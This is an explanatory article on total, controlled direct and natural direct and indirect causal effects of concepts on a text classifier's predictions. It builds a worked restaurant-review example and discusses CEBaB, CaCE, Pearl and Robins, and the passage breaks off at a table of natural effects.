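# Direct, Indirect and Total Effects of a Concept on a Classifier's Predictions

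## How concepts, a text and a classifier are causally connected

A text classifier is a program that takes a text and returns a label, such as "spam" or "four stars", or a score for each possible label. Most classifiers in use today are neural networks with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and inspecting those numbers reveals very little about why a particular text got a low score. Researchers therefore often explain a classifier in terms of concepts, which are properties of the input that people can name and judge, such as the quality of service in a restaurant review. The explanation is a number that measures how much the output changes when the concept changes.

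Changing one concept often changes another, so the size of a concept's effect on a classifier's predictions is ambiguous. The total effect includes all the consequences of changing the concept. The direct effect leaves out any influence that reaches the classifier through other concepts, and the indirect effect includes only that influence.

A diner has a slow, rude waiter and is annoyed by the time the food arrives, so a fish they would have enjoyed on another evening seems bland. They write a review complaining about both the waiter and the fish. A classifier that receives only the text of the review, and scores it from 0 (unfavourable) to 1 (favourable), gives it a low score. How much of the low score comes from the service?

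### The restaurant graph

A causal graph is a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly influences. The restaurant case needs four arrows:

- service → food
- service → text
- food → text
- text → classifier's score

"Food" here means the diner's judgement of the food. The cook may have done exactly the same job on both evenings.

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2022) includes a graph of this kind for its collection of restaurant reviews. The graph starts from a state of affairs, one person evaluating one restaurant in a particular way. That state influences four aspects of the meal (food, service, ambiance and noise), which shape the review, and the review goes into a classifier. *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon et al., 2023) adds a separate node for the diner's own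 star rating, which the same four aspects influence. Separating the rating from the classifier's prediction is useful because service can matter a lot to diners and little to a classifier, or the other way round.

The arrow from service to food is an addition. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, describe the CEBaB graph as four concepts in simple relationships, with no hierarchy among them. Whether the arrow belongs there is a question about diners, and a pile of reviews cannot settle it alone. When two concepts go together in a set of texts, as Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021), in *CausaLM*, point out, one may influence the other or the two may share a common cause. (A different sort of graph describes the concepts as a model perceives them, and its arrows are claims about the model; *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) has a method for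 recovering one.)

A text can also convey a concept without naming it. Feder and colleagues give the example of a news article about a politician. Even if the name were deleted everywhere, a program could probably still work out whom the article is about. A review can likewise convey bad service just by mentioning a forty-minute wait for the bill.

### An example in numbers

The rest of the discussion uses an invented example. Service S and food F each take the value 1 (good) or 0 (poor). Half the reviews have good service. Diners judge the food good 80% of the time when the service is good and 40% when it is poor, so P(F=1 | S=1) = 0.8 and P(F=1 | S=0) = 0.4. Service and food have no common cause. The last column gives the classifier's mean score over all the reviews that diners write in each situation.

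| Service | Food | Share of reviews | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| poor (0) | poor (0) | 30% | 0.1 |
| poor (0) | good (1) | 20% | 0.5 |
| good (1) | poor (0) | 10% | 0.3 |
| good (1) | good (1) | 40% | 0.9 |

Good food adds 0.4 to the score when the service is poor and 0.6 when it is good, so the two concepts interact.

All four combinations occur, which matters because measuring the effect of one concept while holding another fixed requires that the first can change without changing the second. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, call such concepts disentangled and assume that theirs are. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, make the same assumption for images and note that it can fail when concepts exclude one another. For example, a review would not describe a dining room as both silent and deafening.

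### Equations and the background state

A causal graph shows which variables influence which, but not by how much. A structural causal model, an idea of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, adds that information. *The Causal Fairness Field Guide* describes it as having four parts: external variables whose values come from outside the model, internal variables whose values the model determines, one equation for each internal variable, and a probability distribution over the external variables. Each equation computes a variable from its direct causes and its own external "noise".

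In the restaurant example, the first equation sets service by a coin flip. The second, for food, assumes that each diner has a degree of fussiness, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and judges the food good if fussiness is below 0.4 + 0.4·S. The threshold is then 0.4 under poor service and 0.8 under good service, which reproduces the two percentages. The third equation turns service, food and the diner's writing habits into a text, and the fourth is the classifier.

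The background state u is everything outside the model that determines a particular case. In this example, it consists of the coin flip, the fussiness and the writing habits of one diner on one evening. It stays the same when we compare a case with its counterfactual, which is the case as it would have been had one thing differed. A diner with fussiness 0.2 likes the food whatever the waiter does, a diner with fussiness 0.9 never likes it, and for a diner with fussiness 0.7 it depends on the service.

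Pearl's method for computing a counterfactual is to work out the background state from what actually happened, set the concept to its new value, and then run the equations with the background state unchanged. Toker and colleagues follow these steps to build their data. They can do the first step exactly because they wrote the equations themselves, and a language model generates their texts from the resulting concept values. Their background state includes an invented author and a story outline, which they hold fixed so that the original and counterfactual texts tell the same story.

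With real reviews, the first step is the hard one. A review that describes poor service and poor food shows only that the diner's fussiness is at least 0.4. Under the equation above, two-thirds of such diners would have liked the food with a better waiter, but nobody can tell from the review whether its author is one of them. Other equations reproduce the 80% and the 40% equally well but imply different outcomes for individual diners.

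### Seeing good food and making the food good

An intervention sets a variable to a value regardless of its usual causes. For example, do(S = 1) replaces the coin flip for service with the constant 1 and leaves every other equation unchanged. In the restaurant, this means an experimenter sends a good waiter to the table no matter who was on shift. On the graph, an intervention removes the arrows that point into the variable, which is why Pearl calls it "surgery", as *Causality, mediation and time* explains.

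Conditioning on good service, by contrast, means selecting the existing reviews that have it. P(F=1 | S=1) is the share of those reviews with F=1, while P(F=1 | do(S=1)) is the probability that F=1 if someone intervened to set S=1.

In the example, two-thirds of the reviews with good food also have good service (40 out of every 60), and their average score is about 0.77. Only a quarter of the reviews with poor food have good service, and their average score is 0.15. Comparing the two groups suggests that good food raises the score by about 0.62. If the food were good at every table and the coin still decided the service, the average score would be halfway between 0.5 and 0.9, or 0.7. If the food were poor at every table, it would be halfway between 0.1 and 0.3, or 0.2. The effect of food is therefore 0.5. The extra 0.12 in the first comparison comes from good service, which tends to accompany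 good food.

Service is a confounder in that calculation because it is a common cause of the concept under study (food) and of something else that influences the output (the text, which service also shapes directly). The effect of service itself has no confounder in this example, so conditioning on service and intervening on it give the same answer. If waiters instead had no influence on how diners judge the food, and the 80% and the 40% arose because well-run restaurants hire both good waiters and good cooks, the reviews would look the same. But sending a good waiter to a table would leave the chance of good food at 60%, the overall average, and the quality of the management would be the confounder.

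In Feder and colleagues' example from political news, a liberal commentator will probably use harsher adjectives about a conservative politician than about an ally, so comparing articles with and without positive adjectives also compares articles about different people. They add that the quantity measured by observation rarely equals the one measured by intervention.

Confusing correlation with causation can produce a wrong explanation, as Goyal and colleagues found in a deliberately simple test. They trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using pictures in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. With enough training data, the network learned to ignore colour, and its prediction stayed the same when they flipped only a bar's colour. The causal concept effect, their name for the average change in the output under an intervention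 on a concept, was therefore zero. Yet TCAV, an explanation method that relies on correlation, gave colour a score of 1.0. The same error can occur with photographs. If cars and bicycles often appear together, such a method may give "car" as a reason for the label "bicycle", even though editing out the cars would barely change the classifier's output.

### Which concepts to hold fixed

A mediator is a concept that is influenced by the changed concept and in turn influences the output. When we measure the effect of service, food is a mediator, because the rude waiter spoils the fish and the spoiled fish lowers the score. When we measure the effect of food in the same graph, service is a confounder. Whether a concept is a mediator or a confounder therefore depends on which concept's effect we are measuring.

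A collider is a variable that two others both influence. Suppose an analyst studies only reviews that contain a complaint, meaning that the service, the food or both were poor. Whether a review contains a complaint depends on both concepts, so it is a collider. In the full set of reviews, good service goes with good food. Among the complaints, every review with good service has poor food, because at least one of the two must be poor, while 40% of those with poor service have good food. The selection alone has reversed the relationship. The text is also a common effect of service and food, so sorting reviews by some feature of their wording can introduce the same distortion.

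Gat and colleagues use these roles to specify how to write a counterfactual text. The text should hold the confounders fixed, because otherwise their influence mixes with that of the target concept. It should leave the colliders and mediators free to change, unless the goal is to measure the direct effect, in which case it should hold the mediators fixed as well. Once the target concept is chosen, the graph determines how to treat confounders and colliders, but the treatment of mediators also depends on which effect one wants to measure.

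### What "direct" can mean when everything passes through the text

Concepts affect the classifier's output only through the text. Goyal and colleagues make the same point about images, where a fixed classifier's output depends on the concepts only through the image itself. In the strictest sense, a concept such as service therefore has no direct effect on the score, because the score would stay the same if the text stayed the same word for word.

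"Direct" here means "not through another named concept". The direct route runs from service to the text to the score, and the indirect route runs from service to food to the text to the score. Matton and colleagues use the word in the same sense in their study of how language models answer questions. They measure a concept's direct effect by changing it while keeping every other concept in the question, and every other feature of the wording, the same. They do this because they expect a model's explanation to mention the concepts that influenced the answer directly, and not those that influenced it only through other concepts.

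The size of a direct effect depends on which concepts an analyst lists. Suppose the analyst adds the tone of the review as a third concept, alongside service and food. A rude waiter makes diners write angrily, and angry writing lowers the score. This influence was part of the direct effect of service, but it becomes indirect once tone is listed, even though the reviews and the classifier have not changed. Feder and colleagues concede that it is not necessarily clear which concepts should be regarded as generating a text, and that the choice depends on the analyst's model of the world. The running example lists only service and food, so any effect of service on the wording that does not go through food counts as direct.

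The last arrow, from text to score, is easy to study because anyone with access to the classifier can run it on any text. The earlier arrows are harder to study because nobody has the review that the same diner would have written about a polite waiter.

### How much does service matter?

Even if someone had that review for every diner, the question "how much does service matter to this classifier?" would still not have a single answer.

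The mean scores from the table show how better service affects the three kinds of diner when all of them start with a rude waiter. The fussiest diner dislikes the food regardless of the service, so a better waiter raises the score from 0.1 to 0.3. The easy-going diner likes the food regardless, and the score rises from 0.5 to 0.9. For the diner in between, the judgement of the food improves along with the service, and the score rises from 0.1 to 0.9. Much of this last increase is arguably due to the food. If this diner's judgement of the food stays poor, better service raises the score by 0.2, and if it stays good, by 0.4. If the waiter stays rude and only the judgement of the food improves, as it would have with good service, the score rises from 0.1 to 0.5, which is also, in a way, an effect of service.

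All of these figures are correct. *Mechanisms and mediation in survival analysis*, which reviews the same problem in medical statistics, lists four effects that researchers in causal inference distinguish: a total effect, two kinds of direct effect and an indirect effect. Their definitions differ in what happens to the food while the service changes.

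## Letting the other concepts follow, or holding them fixed

The simplest thing to do with the food is to leave it alone and let it respond to the waiter. The total effect of a concept is the change in the classifier's output when someone sets the concept to a new value and every concept that it influences follows. If Y stands for the score and E for an average over all diners, the total effect of service is

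E[Y | do(S=1)] − E[Y | do(S=0)]

Medical researchers use the same quantity. *Causal mediation analysis* defines it as the average difference in an outcome between everyone in a population receiving a treatment and no one receiving it, which is what a randomised trial estimates. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first published in 2001, considers it the easiest causal quantity to interpret, define and estimate.

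If every table gets a good waiter, 80% of diners judge the food good and their reviews average 0.9, while the other diners' reviews average 0.3. The overall average is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. If every table gets a rude waiter, the overall average is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26. The total effect of service is therefore 0.78 − 0.26 = 0.52.

### The total effect for one review

For a single diner with background state u, the total effect is Y₁(u) − Y₀(u), where Y₁(u) is the score of the review this diner would write after good service and Y₀(u) is the score of the review they would write after poor service. Pearl's three steps for the review that describes poor service and poor food are as follows.

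1. Infer the background state. The coin came up "poor service". The fussiness lies somewhere between 0.4 and 1. The writing habits are whatever produced this text.
2. Set the concept. Service becomes good, whatever the coin showed.
3. Recompute everything downstream. The threshold for food rises to 0.8, so two-thirds of the diners who could have written this review now like the food. The text changes to match, and the classifier scores the new text.

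The mean scores rise by 0.8 for those diners' reviews and by 0.2 for the other third, so the expected total effect for this review is 0.6, which brings its score to 0.7. An analyst who skipped the first step and gave this diner the general 80% chance of liking the food would expect a score of 0.78 after better service. That is too high, because someone who has already disliked the food is fussier than average.

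Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, found the same gap with a real classifier. They trained a network to judge whether the person in a celebrity photograph is young, and built a causal model in which age influences grey hair and glasses. An image generator then redrew the photographs to fit new concept values. The classifier still labelled one young woman "young" when the generator changed only her age, but "old" when it also gave her grey hair, glasses or both. The probability that the classifier would call her old if she were old is therefore the probability that ageing would have given her grey hair or glasses, which is 0.121 under their causal model. Sampling hair and glasses afresh, without regard to the original picture, gave 0.137, and holding them fixed gave zero.

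Because the data do not determine the equations, Bjøru and colleagues also computed the answer under every set of equations that fits their data and their graph. The answers ranged from 0.121 to 0.138. The restaurant example has a range too. Suppose half of the diners who like the food after rude service would dislike it if the waiter were polite. The 80% and the 40% still hold as long as everyone who disliked the food after rude service would have liked it after good service. The expected score of our review after better service is then 0.9 instead of 0.7, but the average total effect is 0.52 whichever equations are true. The range for a single case can be much wider. Bjøru and colleagues warn that for rare observations it can run from 0 to 1, so that two models that fit the data equally well lead to opposite explanations of the same prediction, each with complete certainty.

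### Holding the food at one stated value

The other option is to stop the food from responding. The controlled direct effect (CDE) is the change in the output when someone changes the concept and holds the mediators at one stated value for everybody. With f for the value of the food,

CDE(f) = E[Y | do(S=1), do(F=f)] − E[Y | do(S=0), do(F=f)]

In 1986, the epidemiologist James Robins considered contrasts of this kind for patients who receive two treatments in sequence. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), every notion of a direct effect concerns whether the outcome would have differed if one cause had been different while another "remained unchanged", and the notions differ only in what "unchanged" means. For the controlled direct effect, it means that the other cause has the same value for everyone.

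In the example, the controlled direct effect of service is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 with poor food at every table and 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 with good food, so it has no single value. The formula

Y = 0.1 + 0.2·S + 0.4·F + 0.2·S·F

reproduces the four mean scores, and changing S from 0 to 1 in it adds 0.2 + 0.2·F. The product term S·F is the interaction between the two concepts. Without it, better service would add 0.2 at every table. *Decomposition of Total Effect with the Notion of Natural Counterfactual Interaction Effect* (2020) contains the same algebra for two mediators, and there too the held values enter the answer only through product terms.

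Some questions need the direct effect at two held values. Pearl's example is a drug that causes headaches. Patients with a headache take aspirin, which may strengthen or weaken the drug's action on the disease. A doctor deciding whether to encourage aspirin during the treatment needs the drug's direct effect both with and without aspirin. Pearl advises choosing the held value to represent the policy under study. In the restaurant example, an owner whose diners all like the food already should look at the 0.4.

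*Practical challenges in mediation analysis* points out that an experiment could in principle measure a controlled direct effect, because the experimenter can set both the exposure and the mediator to known values for everybody. The closest equivalent for texts is editing. Rewriting the remarks about the waiter and leaving those about the food alone gives a held-fixed counterfactual, while also rewriting the remarks about the food wherever the diner's judgement would have changed gives a propagated one. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) makes the same distinction for images. Its direct effect comes from changing one attribute of a picture while the mediators keep their observed values, and its total effect lets the mediators change too.

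### Subtracting one from the other

The total effect minus the controlled direct effect is not a single "indirect effect", because it depends on the value at which the other concepts are held. In the example, it is 0.52 − 0.2 = 0.32 with the food held at poor and 0.52 − 0.4 = 0.12 with the food held at good.

Subtracting a controlled direct effect from the total effect can give a nonzero answer even when there is no indirect effect, so the two answers are not simply indirect effects that vary as direct ones do. Suppose that 60% of diners like the food whatever the waiter does. Service no longer influences food, so food is not a mediator and the indirect effect is zero. A good waiter at every table gives an average score of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66 and a rude one gives 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34, so the total effect is 0.32. The controlled direct effects are still 0.2 and 0.4, since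 the classifier and the reviews in each of the four situations are the same as before. Subtracting them from the total effect gives 0.12 and −0.08 instead of zero.

*Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (Didelez, Dawid and Geneletti, 2012) gives one reason why the difference between the total effect and a controlled direct effect makes little sense as an indirect effect. The controlled direct effect can depend on the value at which a variable is held, even when that variable does not respond to the treatment. Intuitively, if nothing is mediated, the direct effect should be the same whatever the held value.

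The 0.12 is 0.6 × 0.2, because six diners in ten like the food anyway and the effect of good service is 0.2 larger for them than for the others. *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* calls this quantity the reference interaction. Statisticians can split a total effect into four parts: the controlled direct effect, the reference interaction, the mediated interaction and the pure indirect effect. The last two arise only if the mediator responds. In the original example, with the food held at poor, the leftover 0.32 includes 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 of reference interaction, and only the remaining 0.24 comes from the waiter changing diners' opinions of the food.

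According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, subtraction does work if the changed variable and the mediator do not interact and the mediator and the outcome have no confounder. If reviews with good service and good food averaged 0.7 instead of 0.9, the interaction would vanish. The total effect would be 0.36, and the controlled direct effect would be 0.2 whether or not the food was good. The difference of 0.16 would equal the effect of good food (0.4) times the rise in the share of diners who like the food (0.4).

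An analyst also cannot get an indirect effect by holding another variable fixed. The direct route from service to the text is a single arrow, and Pearl observes that there is no variable along it to hold. The analyst could hold the service fixed and vary the food, but in the example this gives 0.4 or 0.6, which is the effect of food. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) says this is not a meaningful definition of an indirect effect. The number would be the same if waiters had no influence on anybody's appetite. Pearl's solution is natural effects, which give each diner their own value for the food.

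### What the causal concept effect measures

Goyal and colleagues define the causal concept effect (CaCE) as the classifier's average output under do(C=1) minus its average output under do(C=0). This is the formula for the total effect, but their equations hold the other concepts fixed. A function h first generates all the concepts together from background noise. The intervention then overwrites the value of one concept, and a second function, g, generates an image from the complete list. Because the other concepts are not recomputed after the intervention, Goyal and colleagues have to assume that one concept can change without the others.

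Goyal and colleagues do not report a result for the restaurant, but one follows from those equations. Each diner first judges the food under whatever service the coin picked, and 60% of the judgements are favourable (half of 80% plus half of 40%). The intervention then sets the service to the same value for every diner and leaves the judgements unchanged. The average score is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66 with good service and 0.34 with poor service, so the CaCE of service is 0.32.

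Averaging the two controlled direct effects, weighted by how often each judgement of the food occurs, gives the same number, 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.32. This is also the total effect in the variant where diners' opinions of the food do not depend on the waiter, because overwriting the service so late has the same result as deleting the arrow from service to food. (0.52 − 0.2 is also 0.32, but only by coincidence.) Didelez and colleagues use the term "standardized direct effect" for this kind of comparison, in which the mediator comes from the same fixed distribution, here 60% good and 40% poor, under both values of the treatment.

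Yet Goyal and colleagues write that this quantity is known in causal inference as the average treatment effect, which normally lets the other concepts change in response. That would give 0.52 in the example. The average treatment effect matches the paper's equations as long as no concept influences another, and differs once the causal graph has an arrow between concepts. The graph in the paper connects two concepts only by a dashed line, for possible confounding by further concepts. If good management were the only link between service and food, the CaCE and the total effect would both be 0.32. Later work has tended to follow the equations. Abraham and colleagues, for instance, change one aspect of a review while holding the others constant, and describe the average result as an estimate of the CaCE.

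The experiments in the 2019 paper instead test whether the measure avoids confounding. The paper's opening example is a case where the presence of cars and the presence of bicycles have a correlation of 0.8. Editing the cars out of a photograph leaves the bicycles in place, so the edited photograph is a counterfactual that holds the other concept fixed.

Goyal and colleagues then returned to the pictures of coloured bars and varied how strongly colour correlated with orientation. Because they drew the bars themselves, they could flip each bar's colour and measure the true CaCE of colour. They also estimated it with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to draw new images like those it was trained on. Their autoencoder took the concept as an input, so it could draw the same picture in both colours. The table compares the true and estimated values with the results of two methods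 that don't intervene on colour: the difference between the average outputs for red and green bars, and TCAV.

| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | True CaCE of colour | Autoencoder's estimate | Difference of group averages | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
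| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With a mild bias the network did not use colour, and with an extreme bias it relied on colour heavily. The difference of averages was too high in every row. A second version of the estimate, which redrew a real image in the other colour, was much worse here, giving 0.30 where the true value was 0.58 and 0.04 where it was 0.39.

They found similar results with photographs of bathrooms and showers into which they had pasted an object. They chose these two classes because a classifier easily confuses them. With more distinct scenes, it learned to ignore the object. When the object appeared in 99% of the bathrooms and 1% of the showers, its true effect was 0.69, the autoencoder's estimate was 0.65 and the difference of averages was 0.84. No true value was available for blonde hair in celebrity portraits, so they used an estimate from a separate image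 generator in its place, and the autoencoder's estimate came close to it.

These are good tests for confounding, but they cannot distinguish a held-fixed effect from a total one. Wherever Goyal and colleagues knew the right answer, the concept they changed had no influence on the other concepts, so the two effects were equal by construction. For example, painting a bar red does not change its orientation, and pasting a dog into a picture of a bathroom does not turn the bathroom into a shower.

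The two approaches give different results in an example from Bjøru and colleagues. In their causal model of faces, makeup influences whether a nose looks pointy and whether the eyebrows look arched. They took the young women without makeup whom a second classifier had labelled "not attractive" and estimated the probability that makeup would change the label. It was 0.410 when the nose and eyebrows followed, and 0.353 when makeup was treated as independent of everything else. The second figure lies below the range compatible with their graph and data (0.401 to 0.442). The choice mattered less for age across the photographs as a group. Changing age flipped the label from young to old with probability 0.972 when hair and glasses followed and 0.966 when they did not. These numbers depend on the graph being correct, and a language model decided the direction of many of its arrows.

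### Concepts that will not stay where they are

Mutually exclusive concepts, such as a silent and a deafening dining room, cannot be held fixed while one of them changes. The usual solution is to treat them as two values of one concept, noise, and state which value changes into which. Goyal and colleagues define a version of the CaCE for a pair of values, a and b, and another that compares a base value with the average of all the others. As printed, the second formula sums over the N − 1 other values but divides by N instead of N − 1, so a concept with no influence would not score exactly zero.

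Using a single concept with several values does not solve the problem in every case. Suppose the concept is whether the diner ate in or took the meal home. A takeaway customer has no waiter, so table service has no value that could be held fixed while "ate in" changes to "took it home". The total effect still makes sense, because the remarks about the waiter drop out of the review, as they would in a real takeaway review.

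Other combinations are conceivable but never occur. Suppose good service made every diner like the food, so that nobody wrote a review with good service and poor food. The total effect could still be calculated from existing reviews, as 0.9 − 0.26 = 0.64. The controlled direct effect at poor food and the CaCE both depend on the mean score of the missing kind of review. An editor could invent such a review and run the classifier on it, but the score would describe the classifier's behaviour on texts that it will not be used on and was probably not trained on.

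Image generators have the same problem, though it is harder to see, because they learn from data in which the combination is rare or absent. Goyal and colleagues warn that an autoencoder trained mostly on images of cars and bicycles together may draw a car when instructed to add a bicycle. The other concepts are then no longer fixed, and the estimate moves towards the mere correlation. Bjøru and colleagues had few images of grey-haired celebrities to train on, and their generated pictures with grey hair were of poorer quality. They acknowledge that this may help explain why grey hair was enough to make their classifier call one young man old.

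Effects are harder to define when one concept is partly defined by another. Suppose an analyst adds "overall experience" to the list, a count of how many of the two, food and service, were good. Improving the service while holding overall experience fixed at one then requires making the food worse, so a review with poor service and good food (0.5) becomes one with good service and poor food (0.3). The "direct effect" of better service comes out at −0.2. The effect of changing overall experience is also poorly defined, because raising it from zero to one adds 0.2 to the score if the service improves and 0.4 if the food does.

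The usual example is total cholesterol, which is by definition the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL. In *Causal Models with Constraints*, Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023) point out that a standard causal model cannot express this, because it permits interventions that set all three quantities at once, even to values where the sum is wrong. They add constraints that rule out such settings, and to make the extension useful they also need a new kind of intervention, which disconnects a variable from its equation. Replacing the parts with the total may not help. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) argues that, under one way of interpreting interventions, a graph with only total cholesterol and heart disease is wrong whichever way the arrow points, although the two are correlated. For a review, it is sensible to list the service and the food, or the overall experience,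 but not all three as separate causes.

### Mediators that nobody has labelled

An analyst cannot deliberately hold a concept fixed if it is not on the list, and the running example's list omits the tone of the review. Two editors might each change "the waiter ignored us" to "the waiter was lovely" in an otherwise furious review. One changes nothing else, while the other also softens the rest of the wording because a diner with a lovely waiter would not have been furious. Both have kept the food fixed as instructed, but the classifier may well score their texts differently.

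Bjøru and colleagues argue for total effects because a direct effect depends on which concepts are listed. If the list contained every visible feature of a face, the direct effect of age would be zero. The total effect is the same whatever the list contains, so they regard it as the more consistent measure.

Pearl also gives an argument for using the direct effect. A contraceptive pill may cause thrombosis, but it also prevents pregnancies, which themselves encourage thrombosis. The pill's total effect depends on how many of the women would otherwise have become pregnant, and so on marital status and much else. Its direct effect reflects a biological relationship that carries over from one society to another. In the restaurant example, the total effect depends on who writes the reviews, but the direct effects depend on which concepts the analyst has thought of. If the same classifier were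 used in a city where diners judge the food without regard to the waiter, the total effect of service would fall from 0.52 to 0.32. The controlled direct effects would remain 0.2 and 0.4 as long as people there wrote about their meals in the same way. If the analyst added tone to the list of concepts, the direct effects would change and the total effect would not.

Missing labels for some concepts also distort the estimated effects of the labelled concepts. Gao and Chen (2024), in *MCCE*, study methods that predict a classifier's output as a linear function of the labelled concepts. In their graph, one state of the world produces both the labelled and the unlabelled concepts. This creates a path from a labelled concept back to the state of the world, then through an unlabelled concept to the output, and controlling for every other labelled concept does not block it. They tested this by hiding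 some of the four aspects of the CEBaB restaurant reviews. For a classifier built on the language model BERT, a simple linear method's error in predicting the effect of an edit rose from 1.10 with one aspect hidden to 1.29 with two.

To correct for this, they construct artificial concepts from the classifier's internal representation of the text, chosen to be uncorrelated with the labelled ones, and add them to the formula. This reduced the errors to 0.99 and 1.02. However, in an exact least-squares fit, adding variables that are uncorrelated with the existing ones leaves the existing coefficients unchanged. If the hidden aspect is correlated with a labelled one, the part they share still counts towards the labelled one. The gain would then have to come from a closer fit to each individual text.

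### Comparing reviews with the same food

Holding the food fixed means intervening to set its quality. Analysts who have only existing reviews often use a similar-looking method, comparing reviews with good and poor service among those in which the food was good. The result can be badly wrong if the food and the score share a hidden cause.

Suppose half of all diners arrive in a cheerful mood, regardless of who will wait on them. Cheerful people write warmly, and the classifier responds only to warmth, scoring their reviews 0.8 and everyone else's 0.2. Neither service nor food affects the score, so the total effect and both controlled direct effects of service are zero. Mood does affect whether diners like the food, but only after poor service. After good service, 80% of diners like the food whatever their mood. After poor service, 60% of the cheerful diners and 20% of the others like it,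 which makes 40% overall, as before.

Among reviews with good food and good service, half the writers are cheerful and the average score is 0.5. Among reviews with good food and poor service, three-quarters of the writers are cheerful, because mostly cheerful people enjoy a meal when the service is poor, and the average score is 0.65. Good service therefore appears to lower the score by 0.15. Among reviews with poor food, the error has the opposite sign, and good service appears to raise the average score by 0.1, from 0.4 to 0.5.

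Food is a collider here, and selecting on it links service with mood. Comparing all reviews with good service to all reviews with poor service, regardless of food, gives 0.5 in both groups, so the estimated effect is zero, which is correct. Editing a single review also gives zero, because the diner's mood is the same in both versions. The bias affects methods that compare different people's reviews and adjust for the mediator.

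An analyst who has labelled the mood can remove the bias by comparing reviews with the same service, the same food and the same mood, and then averaging over moods in their overall proportions. Here that gives 0.5 in both cases. The calculation needs more care if the waiter also affects the mood, which is likely enough. Mood is then a mediator for the effect of service and at the same time a confounder for the effect of food. Didelez and colleagues describe the correct adjustment, which Robins worked out in the 1980s and which goes by the name of the g-formula. It weights each mood by how common it is after the service in question:

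E[Y | do(S=s), do(F=f)] = Σₘ E[Y | S=s, F=f, M=m] · P(M=m | S=s)

Suppose 70% of diners are cheerful after good service and 30% after poor service. Regardless of the food, the formula gives 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 for good service and 0.38 for poor service. The controlled direct effect of service with food held fixed is 0.24, all of which passes through mood. If the analyst also holds mood fixed, the effect is zero.

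## Natural direct and indirect effects

To divide the total effect of 0.52 into a part that runs through the food and a part that does not, an analyst has to cut the link from the waiter to the diner's opinion of the food while letting diners disagree about the food as much as they normally do. Natural effects do this by giving each diner the opinion they would have had with one particular waiter. Holding the food at one stated value does not divide the total, and neither does subtracting the resulting effect from it.

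### From pure effects to natural ones

Natural direct and indirect effects come from epidemiology. *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) looked for a way to separate an exposure's direct effect on a disease from the effect that passes through an intermediate variable. *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects* (Robins and Richardson, 2010) explains the "pure direct effect" with a trial in which some people quit smoking and others carry on. Smoking may cause heart attacks by raising blood pressure or in some other way. The pure direct effect of smoking is the difference it would make to heart attacks if each person's blood pressure stayed as it would have been had they quit.

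Robins and Greenland's results were mostly negative. They proved that a crossover trial cannot separate the direct and indirect effects without special assumptions. In the restaurant example, every diner would visit twice, once with a polite waiter and once with a rude one, in random order. The experimenter would learn each diner's opinion of the food and review score on both evenings. But the pure direct effect requires combining the polite waiter with the opinion of the food that the diner formed under the rude one, and this combination occurs on neither evening.

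An experimenter who could also assign the diners' opinions of the food at random would learn all four mean scores. According to Robins and Greenland, this is enough to separate the direct and indirect effects as long as the exposure and the intermediate variable never interact. Better service would then add the same amount to the score at every table, so it would not matter which diners held which opinion. If the two variables do interact, as service and food do in the example, even this trial cannot separate the effects.

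Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, says that researchers then abandoned these effects for nine years because they thought the effects had no empirical content. His 2001 paper revived them. It kept the 1992 definition, renamed the effects from "pure" to "natural", and gave conditions under which they can be estimated from data despite an interaction.

The 2001 paper also explained why natural effects are useful. In Pearl's example, a drug causes headaches, which patients treat with aspirin. The manufacturer wants to remove this side effect and asks whether the drug will still work. Patients will still take aspirin for other headaches, some more than others. A controlled direct effect doesn't answer the question because it gives everyone the same amount of aspirin. Removing the side effect means removing an arrow from the graph, which is different from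 setting a variable to a value.

### Good service, with the food as after poor service

Let F₀ be the opinion of the food that a diner would have after poor service and F₁ the opinion they would have after good service. Let Y(s, f) be the score of the diner's review when the service is s and the opinion of the food is f. Then Y(1, F₀) is the score under good service with the food as the diner would have judged it under poor service. It is a nested counterfactual, because one "would have" sits inside another. The natural direct and indirect effects of service are

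NDE = E[Y(1, F₀)] − E[Y(0, F₀)]

NIE = E[Y(0, F₁)] − E[Y(0, F₀)]

For the direct effect, the service improves while each diner's opinion of the food stays as it would have been with poor service. For the indirect effect, the service stays poor while each diner's opinion of the food changes to what it would have been with good service. The table gives the mean scores for the three kinds of diner.

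| Diner | Share | Y(0, F₀) | Y(1, F₀) | Y(0, F₁) | Y(1, F₁) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes the food either way | 40% | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Likes it only after good service | 40% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Dislikes it either way | 20% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average | | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.78 |

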